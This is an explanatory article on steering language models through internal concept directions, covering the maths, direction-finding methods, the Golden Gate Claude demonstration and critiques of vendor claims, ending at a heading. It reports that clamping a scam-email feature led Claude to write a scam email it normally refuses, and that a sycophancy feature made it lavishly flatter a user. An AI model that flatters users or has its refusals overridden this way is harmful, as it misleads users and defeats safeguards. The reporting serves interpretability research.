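# Steering Language Models by Concept: Control, Explanation and Reliability

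## What is concept steering?

Concept steering changes what a language model writes by strengthening or weakening its internal representation of a concept while the model runs. The concept can be a topic, a tone, a language or a trait such as honesty. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Most papers use the terms "activation steering" or "steering vectors". The most common form is a single vector addition, repeated at each step of the text.

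The techniques behind concept steering predate today's chatbots. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, trace the next step to image generation, where a 2016 paper extracted vectors for visual attributes and used them to alter generated images. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), early methods for text used an auxiliary classifier to optimise the model's internal states, and later work found that simply adding a precomputed direction was enough.

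Advocates have presented steering as a way both to control the text a model produces and to explain it. Evidence that steering controls the text does not necessarily show that it explains the text. Understanding why requires knowing what happens inside the model between the prompt and the reply.

### From text to probabilities

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every list, drawing on the tokens that came before, so halfway up the stack the list for "it" may carry information about what "it" refers to. Papers often call this running total the "residual stream". The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation, usually written h. One can picture h as a point in a space with one dimension for each number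 in the list, typically thousands.

At the top of the stack the model has to choose a next token. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this step compactly. The text so far, x, has become a final vector λ(x), and the model also stores one vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing gives a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

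P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

Suppose the text is "For a small flat, the best pet is a" and only three next words are possible, with logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "fish" and 0 for "dog". Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model either samples a token with those probabilities or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), then appends it to the text and runs again. The effect of a small change to a hidden state can therefore grow, because one different token changes the input for everything that follows.

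### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an idealised version in which a hidden state is a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. If this version were exactly true, adding more of c₁ would strengthen the first concept without changing the others.

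Researchers have used "linear" in at least three senses, which Park and colleagues distinguish. It can mean that pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all differ along the same line. It can mean that a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, can detect whether the concept is present. Or it can mean that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts, which is the sense that steering requires.

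They prove that adding the right kind of direction to the final vector λ can change one concept without changing another. If λ̄ is the male-to-female direction, adding cλ̄ to λ changes the logit of every word y by c·λ̄ᵀγ(y). The logit of "queen" minus that of "king" then rises by c·λ̄ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is positive when c is positive, so "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king". For "king" and its French equivalent "roi", the difference between the γ vectors represents language. Its product with λ̄ is zero, so the gap between those two logits stays the same and the output does not drift into French.

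But that zero comes from the definition. Park and colleagues count a vector as the representation of gender only if it leaves alone every concept that can vary independently of gender. Whether a trained model contains such vectors has to be tested, and they found evidence of them for a range of concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The theorem also covers only the last vector the model computes before its output words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that experimenters mostly get their best results at earlier layers. In one broad study of traits such as refusal and truthfulness, steering worked best at the 15th layer of 28, for which nobody has a proof.

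The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use for two-digit addition in a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can be explained by having picked the wrong feature.

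The choice of feature matters a great deal. In a model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, so the general hypothesis is a working assumption that anyone steering a model has to check again for each concept.

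*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) adds to the linear hypothesis a second one, superposition, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Pushing along one such direction also pushes slightly along many others, which is another reason to expect imperfect results from steering.

### The basic operation

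Steering replaces a hidden state with a shifted copy of itself:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, and v is the concept direction. One common method for finding v, difference-in-means, subtracts the average hidden state on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Another takes v from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express hidden states as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Both methods work on a finished model, whereas a concept bottleneck is a layer of labelled concepts that designers build in from the start. Finally, α is the steering strength, and setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged.

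The formula does not specify where to apply it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes typical choices. It computes v as the average activation on one class of responses minus the average on the rest, scaled to length 1. During generation, it adds αv at every token position at layer 40, halfway through the network, so the remaining layers can act on the change. It uses greedy decoding so that only α can account for a difference between two outputs, and it includes α = 0 as a control.

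Papers can use different scales for steering strength, so a strength of 2 in one may not be equivalent to a strength of 2 in another. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) multiplies the raw difference between two averages by values from −5 to 5. Wu and colleagues rescale their direction to length 1, then set α to a factor times the highest activation they observed for that concept.

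A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative α suppresses it. The effect of suppression depends on whether the concept has an opposite. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries for sentiment, negative strengths made them gloomy rather than just less cheerful, because the opposite end of the sentiment direction is negative sentiment. When they steered for a topic, which has no obvious opposite, negative strengths just made the topic less prominent.

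Clamping is a different operation that often goes by the same name. Instead of adding a fixed amount, it sets the concept to a fixed level. Write a for the amount of the concept already in h; if v has length 1, one can measure a by multiplying h and v together number by number and summing. Clamping to a level c is then

h ← h + (c − a)v

If one token has a = 0.5 and another has a = 4, adding 6 gives 6.5 and 10, so the second token still carries more of the concept. Clamping to 6 sets both to 6, which erases whatever the context had contributed to a. With a sparse autoencoder, a is the feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times the highest value they had seen, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

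The literature does not consistently distinguish between adding and clamping. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes its method as adding a constant in the direction of a feature, but refers readers for details to the earlier paper, which clamped features. It also lists alternatives it did not test: multiplying features that are already active, removing a direction, and changing one feature only when another is active.

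### One request, four forms of control

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I live in a small flat and work long hours. Which pet should I get?", and the company running the chatbot wants its answers to take cost into account.

The easiest method to try is prompting. The company puts a line such as "Consider the user's budget" before the question. Because only the input changes, this works with any model the company can send text to. Wu and colleagues automated the method by having a language model write a suitable prompt for each concept. They also note the familiar weakness that users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions.

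Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The company collects answers that discuss food bills and vet's fees and trains the model further on them. This requires examples, computing time, and either access to the weights or a provider willing to do the training, though the number of examples can be modest. Wu and colleagues used 72 per concept. After training, the new behavior applies to every request, even where it is unwanted, until someone restores the old weights.

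To steer the model, the company finds a direction for cost and adds a multiple of it to the hidden states in some middle layer as the model works on its reply, leaving the question and the weights unchanged. The multiple sets the strength of the steering and can differ from one request to the next. The company must be able to read and overwrite hidden states while the model runs. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, and so can the firm that hosts a closed model, but a customer using a chat window cannot.

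The company can also act on the model's output. It might raise the logits of "cheap", "fee" and "budget" before the model samples each token, which requires access to the logits or a service that accepts adjustments to them. Or it might generate several replies and discard those that never mention money, which requires only the finished text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), for example, works at the output level. Individual tokens are an unreliable sign of a concept, because "a cheap trick" contains a favoured word without being about money, and a sentence about which animals eat the least may be about cost without containing any.

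In the softmax formula, adding αv to the final vector adds αvᵀγ(y) to the logit of each word y, whatever the user asked. Steering at this point is therefore a fixed reweighting of the vocabulary. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the altered state together with the rest of the text, so the same addition could lead to "hamster" in one sentence and "adoption fee" in another. This dependence on context is the appeal of steering inside the model, but it also makes the result harder to predict.

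### What counts as controlled text

Controllable generation requires that the concept appear in the reply, that the reply still answer the request, and that the text stay fluent. The first requirement is easy to meet on its own. A chatbot could respond to the pet question with "budget budget budget", which brings up cost but is neither fluent nor an answer.

*AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues' benchmark for comparing methods of control, combines these demands into one score. An LLM judge, a language model that grades text, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it works in the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which counts as zero if any of them is zero. A fluent essay on household budgeting that never mentions the pet might get 2, 0 and 2, while sensible, fluent pet advice that never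 mentions money might get 0, 2 and 2. Each would have an ordinary average of 1.33 but an overall score of 0.

None of the three scores measures whether the reply is true. A fluent, relevant answer that quotes an invented price for a hamster could get full marks. Braun and colleagues steered summaries of real articles and found that strong steering led models to make up facts that fit the concept. The scores also don't reflect off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the person steering did not ask for, unless they spoil the reply.

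### Control and explanation

If the steering works, the chatbot now recommends a hamster, saying that a dog costs too much. The company has achieved control, because the output changed as it wanted. This doesn't establish that the company has found where the model represents cost, or that cost would have been the reason if the unsteered model had also recommended a hamster.

Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe may detect the concept of cost in a hidden state even though the later layers don't use it to produce the answer. Steering gives better evidence of use because it changes the output, but it shows only that the later layers respond when the hidden state is moved in this direction, possibly much further than the model ever moves it on its own. To explain why the unsteered model recommended a hamster, one would have to find the cost direction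 active in the unsteered run, remove it and see whether the recommendation changed.

A method can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering with it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts, with an average score of 0.940, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Steering with the directions from those same probes scored an average of only 0.098 out of 2. Anthropic found a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features. Its researchers chose features by looking at the texts in which each one was active, but this did not reliably predict what would happen when they turned a feature up.

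## What benefits have been claimed for it?

Advocates say steering improves on prompting and fine-tuning. Their claims appear in academic papers, in Anthropic's publications and on the website of Guide Labs, a start-up that builds language models with labelled concepts inside them. Some claims are about cost and others about reliability, and a method could easily be cheap but unreliable.

### The claims and their conditions

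The simplest claim is that steering needs no retraining. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other to get a direction. They reported the best results at the time for making negative text positive and toxic text less toxic. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs also promises a way to amplify or suppress concepts without retraining.

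Steering saves money only if finding the direction costs less than fine-tuning would have. Finding it by subtraction costs almost nothing. But a sparse autoencoder must itself be trained, and Guide Labs had to train a whole language model around its concepts. Those methods save money only when the result is reused for many concepts.

Turner and colleagues also claim that a single pair of prompts is enough data. But a direction computed from one pair contains every difference between the two prompts. If someone contrasts "a cheap hamster" with "an expensive dog", the direction will reflect species as well as price. The claim holds only if accidental differences are small or have no effect on the later layers.

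A small test by Templeton and colleagues suggests that steering with a direction computed from a handful of examples often fails. They took seven concepts that they could already steer with autoencoder features and computed a difference-in-means direction for each. These directions worked about as well as the features for two of the concepts but failed for the other five, which included secrecy and sycophancy. Choosing concepts for which features already worked favoured the features, and the researchers expected the simple directions to do better with more examples.

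Another claimed benefit is that steering is adjustable. Anthropic says that it can tune the strength of a feature up or down and see corresponding changes in behaviour. The steering formula contains a number that can be adjusted smoothly, but the output does not necessarily change smoothly with it. For this control to be useful, small adjustments would have to produce small changes, further adjustments would have to keep moving the text in the same direction, and the effect would have to be similar from one prompt to the next.

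Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a post for Guide Labs, adds that users can combine several concepts at once, which he calls "concept algebra". His examples include a health assistant that has to give medical guidance while taking account of the legal consequences. Adding two vectors is always possible, but the claim is that their effects add up too. Suppose v₁ and v₂ both have length 1 and someone adds α₁v₁ + α₂v₂. The amount of the first concept then rises by

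α₁ + α₂(v₁ · v₂)

If v₁ and v₂ are both added at strength 5 and their overlap v₁ · v₂ is 0.2, the activation's component along v₁ rises by 6 instead of 5. Even with no overlap, the later layers might respond differently to the two concepts together than to each alone.

Nguyen also objects that hostile inputs can override a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot. Steering has an implied advantage here, since nothing a user types can delete an edit to the hidden states. But the later layers process the edit together with the user's text, so a hostile prompt could still counteract the edit's effect on the output.

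An experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows that an internal edit can strongly affect a model's behavior. When they clamped a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest observed level, Claude wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write. But the user had asked for an email requesting money, so the edit and the prompt both favored that result. Testing the edit's strength would require a prompt that conflicts with the edit.

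Finally, steering is said to let people inspect the cause of each change. Guide Labs says that every prediction by its model splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts. With any form of steering, the operator knows which edit changed the output. Knowing the edit is informative only if the label on the direction describes what the direction does. A 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes two features that both seem to stand for "green" but promote and suppress completely different features later in the model. An operator choosing by label could easily pick the wrong one.

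### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering began on 21 May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic was then offering to the public. They had trained three sparse autoencoders, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on hidden states from the model's middle layer. They chose that layer because they expected it to contain abstract concepts. Each autoencoder approximates a hidden state x as

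x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how active that feature is. Training minimises the error in this approximation plus a penalty on activity, which keeps most of the f's at zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

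To find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers gave the model the bridge's name and looked at which features were most active on the word "Bridge". The top one responded to the bridge itself. Others near the top responded to the word "bridge" in several languages or to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade about 1,000 examples of text that activated the feature, and it rated all the strongest examples highly consistent with the label. The feature also responded to the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in various languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

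The dictionary captured only part of each hidden state, so the researchers split the state into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error. To clamp the feature, they changed it in the reconstruction and added the error back unchanged, at every token position. With the feature clamped, the model no longer said it had no physical form when asked about it. Anthropic quotes the new reply as "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…".

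Later that week Anthropic put the altered model on its website for 24 hours. When visitors asked how to spend $10, it was likely to suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison reported in a blog post at the time, *Golden Gate Claude*, that he asked the model to name a pet pelican and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

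Another feature in the paper represented sycophantic praise. Normally, when a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude replied that it was an old idiom. With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius".

When researchers set a feature for code errors to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that a program with a misspelt variable would have produced without the mistake. They also amplified a feature for addition and asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

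These experiments showed that features found inside a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, can change what it writes. The researchers had labelled the features by reading texts in which they were active, then switched them on in conversations where they were inactive. The model's behaviour changed to match the labels, which would be unlikely if the features merely accompanied the concepts. The model was also much larger than those in most earlier steering experiments.

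Anthropic's bridge edit did not establish that a steered model remains useful. Anthropic called it "a precise, surgical change", which fairly describes changing one feature out of millions. Its effect on the conversation was much less precise, since Anthropic reported that the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, whether or not it was relevant.

The experiments also showed little about subtle behaviour. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond any level seen in the autoencoder's training data to get an interesting effect. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the right value differed from feature to feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the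 label "Golden Gate Bridge" at very high activation levels, but adds that Anthropic's own grading found the bridge irrelevant to the median text that activates the feature.

It is easy to notice when a model puts a bridge in a love story, but much harder to judge a slight change in fairness or caution from a few sample replies. Anthropic's later experiments on social bias used benchmark questions instead.

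The dictionary also had gaps. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, so an operator who wants to amplify a particular concept may find no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they were testing whether features had causal effects, and that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering.

### Guide Labs' case against the other methods

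In February 2026 Nguyen argued that prompting, fine-tuning and post-hoc steering are unreliable, and that dependable control requires a model designed for it. His example was Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that routes its predictions through labelled concepts.

The company stands to gain from this conclusion. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million to help bring such models to market, and *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform that runs on Steerling-8B. The argument could still be right, but Nguyen understates the case for each of the dismissed methods.

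Besides the risk from hostile users, Nguyen objects that examples placed in a prompt take up space and often fail to generalise. He adds that a successful prompt doesn't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result, so nothing carries over when the goal changes. The best reply is that many users aren't hostile. Someone who asks for a cheerful birthday poem wants the instruction to work, though Nguyen's objection still holds for a determined attacker. A prompt can also express a condition, such as "mention cost only if the user asks about dogs", which a single direction can't. And a company can try the same prompt on next year's model, whereas a concept direction is specific to the model it came from.

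He criticises fine-tuning because it changes weights globally, so suppressing one behaviour can silently damage others. He says that even modest changes can take thousands of labelled examples, and that each new goal requires full retraining. That overstates what fine-tuning usually requires, and Wu and colleagues used far fewer examples. A common form of fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so an operator can switch the extra ones off. Silent damage is a real risk, but steering carries it too. Golden Gate Claude's steering also affected its answers to unrelated questions, such as requests for financial advice. A useful comparison would measure how much damage each method does for the same amount of control.

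Nguyen argues that researchers using post-hoc methods are searching for controllable concepts in a model that may never have had them. Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, similarly writes in the current version of the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse engineering trained models has failed to deliver systems that people can reliably steer.

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence against the stronger version of this argument, because researchers found a working control for the Golden Gate Bridge concept in Claude 3 Sonnet, which nobody had designed to have one. Post-hoc methods also apply to models that people already use. Switching to Steerling-8B means accepting a model that, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), performs within about 10% of similarly sized open models on average.

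Nguyen's argument is stronger when he says that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use, and that two edits made together may not produce the sum of their separate effects. The bridge demonstration couldn't settle the second point because Anthropic changed one feature at a time.

But a model with a built-in concept layer may still have these problems. Nguyen argues that control is predictable because each logit is a linear function of the concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) found that injecting concepts into Steerling strongly raised the probability of related words, but notes that the injections enter at early layers, leaving much non-linear processing before the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and a conventional model, and concludes in its title that such methods "cannot correct language model errors".

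Nguyen's evaluation compared Steerling-8B with steering on and off, scoring the replies for concept and quality. It did not test a prompted or fine-tuned alternative or measure resistance to attack, so it offers no direct evidence that Guide Labs' method is more reliable than the ones he criticises.

### Questions an experiment could answer

- **Retraining:** Can steering match fine-tuning on the same model and task at lower total cost, including the cost of finding the direction?
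- **Data:** Does a direction computed from a few examples still work on prompts unlike those examples?
- **Dial:** As the strength rises, does the concept become steadily more prominent while the reply stays fluent and relevant?
- **Combination:** When an operator steers two concepts together, does each change as much as it would alone?
- **Hostile prompts:** Does steering hold up better than a system prompt when users try to defeat it?
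- **Cause:** Does a direction's label predict the effect of amplifying it, and does removing the direction from an unsteered run change the behaviour that it supposedly explains?
- **Side effects:** Do accuracy and unrelated behaviour stay the same?

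## How is a concept found inside a trained model?

Most methods start with two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without. The researcher runs both through the model, records the hidden states at some layer and looks for a direction that separates the groups. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from ordinary text, and someone then has to work out what each one represents.

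Labelled texts are cheap now that language models can write them. For each concept in *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 72 answers that included the concept. For contrast, they used 72 ordinary answers from the model they planned to steer. This cost about $0.008 per concept.

### Averages and principal components

Difference-in-means is the simplest method:

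v = mean(H₊) − mean(H₋)

H₊ holds the hidden states from texts with the concept and H₋ those from texts without it. Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands and that the concept is cost. Two texts about cost give (2, 0) and (2, 6), and two texts about other things give (−2, −2) and (−2, 2). The averages are (2, 3) and (−2, 0), so

v = (2, 3) − (−2, 0) = (4, 3)

This vector has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each state's numbers by the matching numbers in this direction and adding the results gives 1.6 and 5.2 for the texts about cost, and −2.8 and −0.4 for the others, so the direction can detect the concept. Adding the direction at strength 5 steers the model by moving the state (−2, 2) to (2, 5).

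In this example, the first number separates the groups perfectly, but the groups overlap on the second. The second number might carry some information about cost, or it might differ between the groups only because the texts about cost happen to be longer. Difference-in-means includes it in either case.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, so the result depends on which vectors go in. Wu and colleagues use only the texts with the concept and subtract their average m:

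w = the unit vector that maximises Σ (w · (h₊ − m))²

In the example, subtracting the average of the two states from each gives (0, −3) and (0, 3), so w is (0, 1). This is the direction in which the two texts about cost differ, and it gives no weight to the first number, which best identifies the concept.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, instead pair each state that has the concept with one that lacks it, and apply PCA to the differences. Pairing the four states in the order given above gives differences of (4, 2) and (4, 4) and a main direction of about (0.79, 0.62), almost the same as the difference-in-means direction. Swapping the partners changes the main direction to (0.45, 0.89). With hundreds of pairs, the choice of partners should matter much less. A related method,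 linear artificial tomography, draws its pairs at random from both groups together, so the states in some pairs don't differ in the concept.

PCA also doesn't determine whether to use w or −w, since both capture the same variation. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the sign that gives higher scores to texts with the concept. Without that step, an attempt to amplify the concept might suppress it.

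### Directions learned by training

A linear probe learns its direction by trying to classify the hidden states. It turns each state into a probability p that the concept is present:

p = sigmoid(h · w)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for states from texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. On the four states above, the direction of w would approach (1, 0), because the first number is enough to classify them all.

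That is ideal for detection, but it could be a mistake for steering if the model also uses the second number when it writes about cost. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' probes detected concepts so well but steered so badly.

Another approach skips detection and trains a vector to make the desired text likely. Wu and colleagues call the result a supervised steering vector. They leave the model's weights alone, add w to every hidden state at one layer, and adjust w to minimise

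−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h ← h + w)

Here x is an instruction and yₜ is the t-th token of an answer that contains the concept. The method doesn't need texts that lack the concept. But the formula doesn't require w to match the model's own representation of cost. A vector that made the model reproduce the length or phrasing of the example answers would also lower the loss.

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, to learn detection and steering together with a single vector. For each token i it first measures how much of the concept is present, counting negative values as zero:

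aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

It then averages the k largest values of a in the text, calls the result ā, and edits every hidden state:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + āw

Training minimises

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h ← h + āw) + λ Σ aᵢ

where the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k, and λ sets its weight. If w responds to nothing in the text, ā is zero, the edit disappears and the desired answer becomes no more likely. Training therefore favours a direction that already shows up on some tokens and that also produces the right text when added. The last term discourages it from responding to all the other tokens. In *AXBENCH*, ReFT-r1 was the only method using directions that came close to fine-tuning.

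A direction learned in one model doesn't fit another, but it may be possible to translate it. Wu and colleagues learned ReFT-r1 directions for thousands of concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and fitted a linear map from one model's directions to the other's. On 500 concepts left out of the fitting, the translated directions had about 86% of the steering score of directions learned directly in the second model. A company could save some work this way when it changes models, though it would need thousands of matched directions to fit the map.

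### The Recursive Feature Machine

In February 2026, *Science* published a study that steered open models towards 512 concepts, using directions from an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of that study, explains how RFM works. The algorithm trains on prompts labelled 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they don't, and as few as 64 prompts can be enough. At each layer, it learns to predict the label from the hidden state of each prompt's last token.

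The predictor compares a new hidden state h with every training state hᵢ:

f(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(h, hᵢ)

K(h, hᵢ) = exp(−√((h − hᵢ)ᵀM(h − hᵢ)) / L)

K measures how similar two states are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by L. The weights αᵢ make the predictions match the labels on the training data. The matrix M determines how distance is measured. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

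The algorithm then asks which changes to a hidden state would most affect the prediction. The gradient ∇f(hᵢ) points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest from hᵢ. Multiplying each gradient by itself as an outer product and averaging gives a new M:

M ← (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose two training states have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average of their outer products, M, has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With this M, a step along the first axis counts for three times as much distance as an equal step along the second. The algorithm refits the predictor with the new distances, recomputes M, and repeats this for several rounds. The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictions were most sensitive. In the example it is (1, 0). As with PCA, someone still has to choose the sign.

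The predictor can learn curved boundaries that a linear probe would miss. Steering, however, uses only a single direction at each layer, adding the top eigenvector multiplied by a constant. Any advantage over a probe in steering must therefore come from finding a better direction.

RFM needs little compute or data. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers needed less than a minute on one A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and fewer than 500 examples to find a concept and steer towards it.

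### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, because its training task is simply to reproduce hidden states. Its encoder computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, h · eᵢ + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and cᵢ is a learned constant. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state with the same kind of sum as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study:

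ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the classic version, training minimises the error plus a sparsity penalty:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

with every decoder direction dᵢ held at length 1, so that the network can't dodge the penalty by shrinking the f's and stretching the d's. Take λ = 0.2. A reconstruction with one feature at level 4 and a squared error of 0.3 has a loss of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. If five features with a total activity of 6 cut the error to 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. Training prefers the single feature, even though it reproduces the hidden state less exactly.

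Some autoencoders instead enforce sparsity by limiting how many features can be active at once. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses a small dictionary of 32 features and allows an average of five to be active.

A feature has an encoder direction eᵢ, which detects the concept, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which is added to steer the model. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 use the same vector for both detection and steering.

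### How features get their labels

After training, an autoencoder's features are numbered directions without names. According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to label them.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open pipeline for labeling features. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern. To check each description, they had a language model use it to predict which new snippets activated the feature. They estimated that writing labels costs $200 per million features,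 which would be about $50 for the largest dictionary in the typical range.

Wu and colleagues took their 500 test concepts from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labels, and complain that such labels are "skewed towards token-level concepts" and miss abstractions. Likely reasons are that the snippets given to the explainer are short and have individual tokens marked. If a feature is active on "fee" in passages about whether someone can afford a pet, the easiest label to write is "the word 'fee'", and the snippets may be too short to show that the passages are about affordability. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long contexts.

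The choice of snippets can narrow the label further. Many pipelines show only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this often produces concise labels that fit those texts but not texts that activate the feature more weakly. Sampling texts across the whole range of activation sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative.

Scoring doesn't always catch a label that names the token but ignores its context. Such a label can still score well on fuzzing, one of Paulo and colleagues' tests, in which the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked in a snippet. It tends to do worse when the scorer has to decide whether a whole snippet activates the feature, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

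These labels pose a further problem for steering because they describe what activates a feature instead of what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They propose labelling such features by their effect on generated text.

Feature labels don't have to be token-level. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, GPT-5 labels each feature by looking for shared style or reasoning in the 15 whole responses that activate it most. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without example texts. It fine-tunes a language model's later layers to put decoder directions into words, then inserts a feature's decoder direction into the model's hidden states to get a label. This also worked for features that weren't in the training data.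 Any of these labels could still be inaccurate, which would matter more for explanation than for control.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Labelled data | Cost | Must someone name the concept first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Texts with and without the concept | One pass through the model, then averaging | Yes |
| Principal components | Texts with the concept, or contrasting pairs | One pass, then a standard matrix calculation | Yes |
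| Linear probe | Texts with and without the concept | One pass, then fitting a small classifier | Yes |
| Supervised steering vector | Answers that contain the concept | Repeated passes to train one vector | Yes |
| ReFT-r1 | Answers with and without the concept | Repeated passes to train one vector | Yes |
| Recursive Feature Machine | From 64 to a few hundred labelled prompts | Under a minute on one A100 | Yes |
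| Sparse autoencoder | None | Training a large dictionary once, then labelling it | No, but someone must find the right feature afterwards |

For a company that already knows it wants to steer for cost, training an autoencoder is a roundabout way to get one direction. An autoencoder makes more sense for someone who wants to discover what a model represents, or who can use one that others have already trained. Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches by using labelled texts to select the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept. This greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

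### The wrong token can hide a concept

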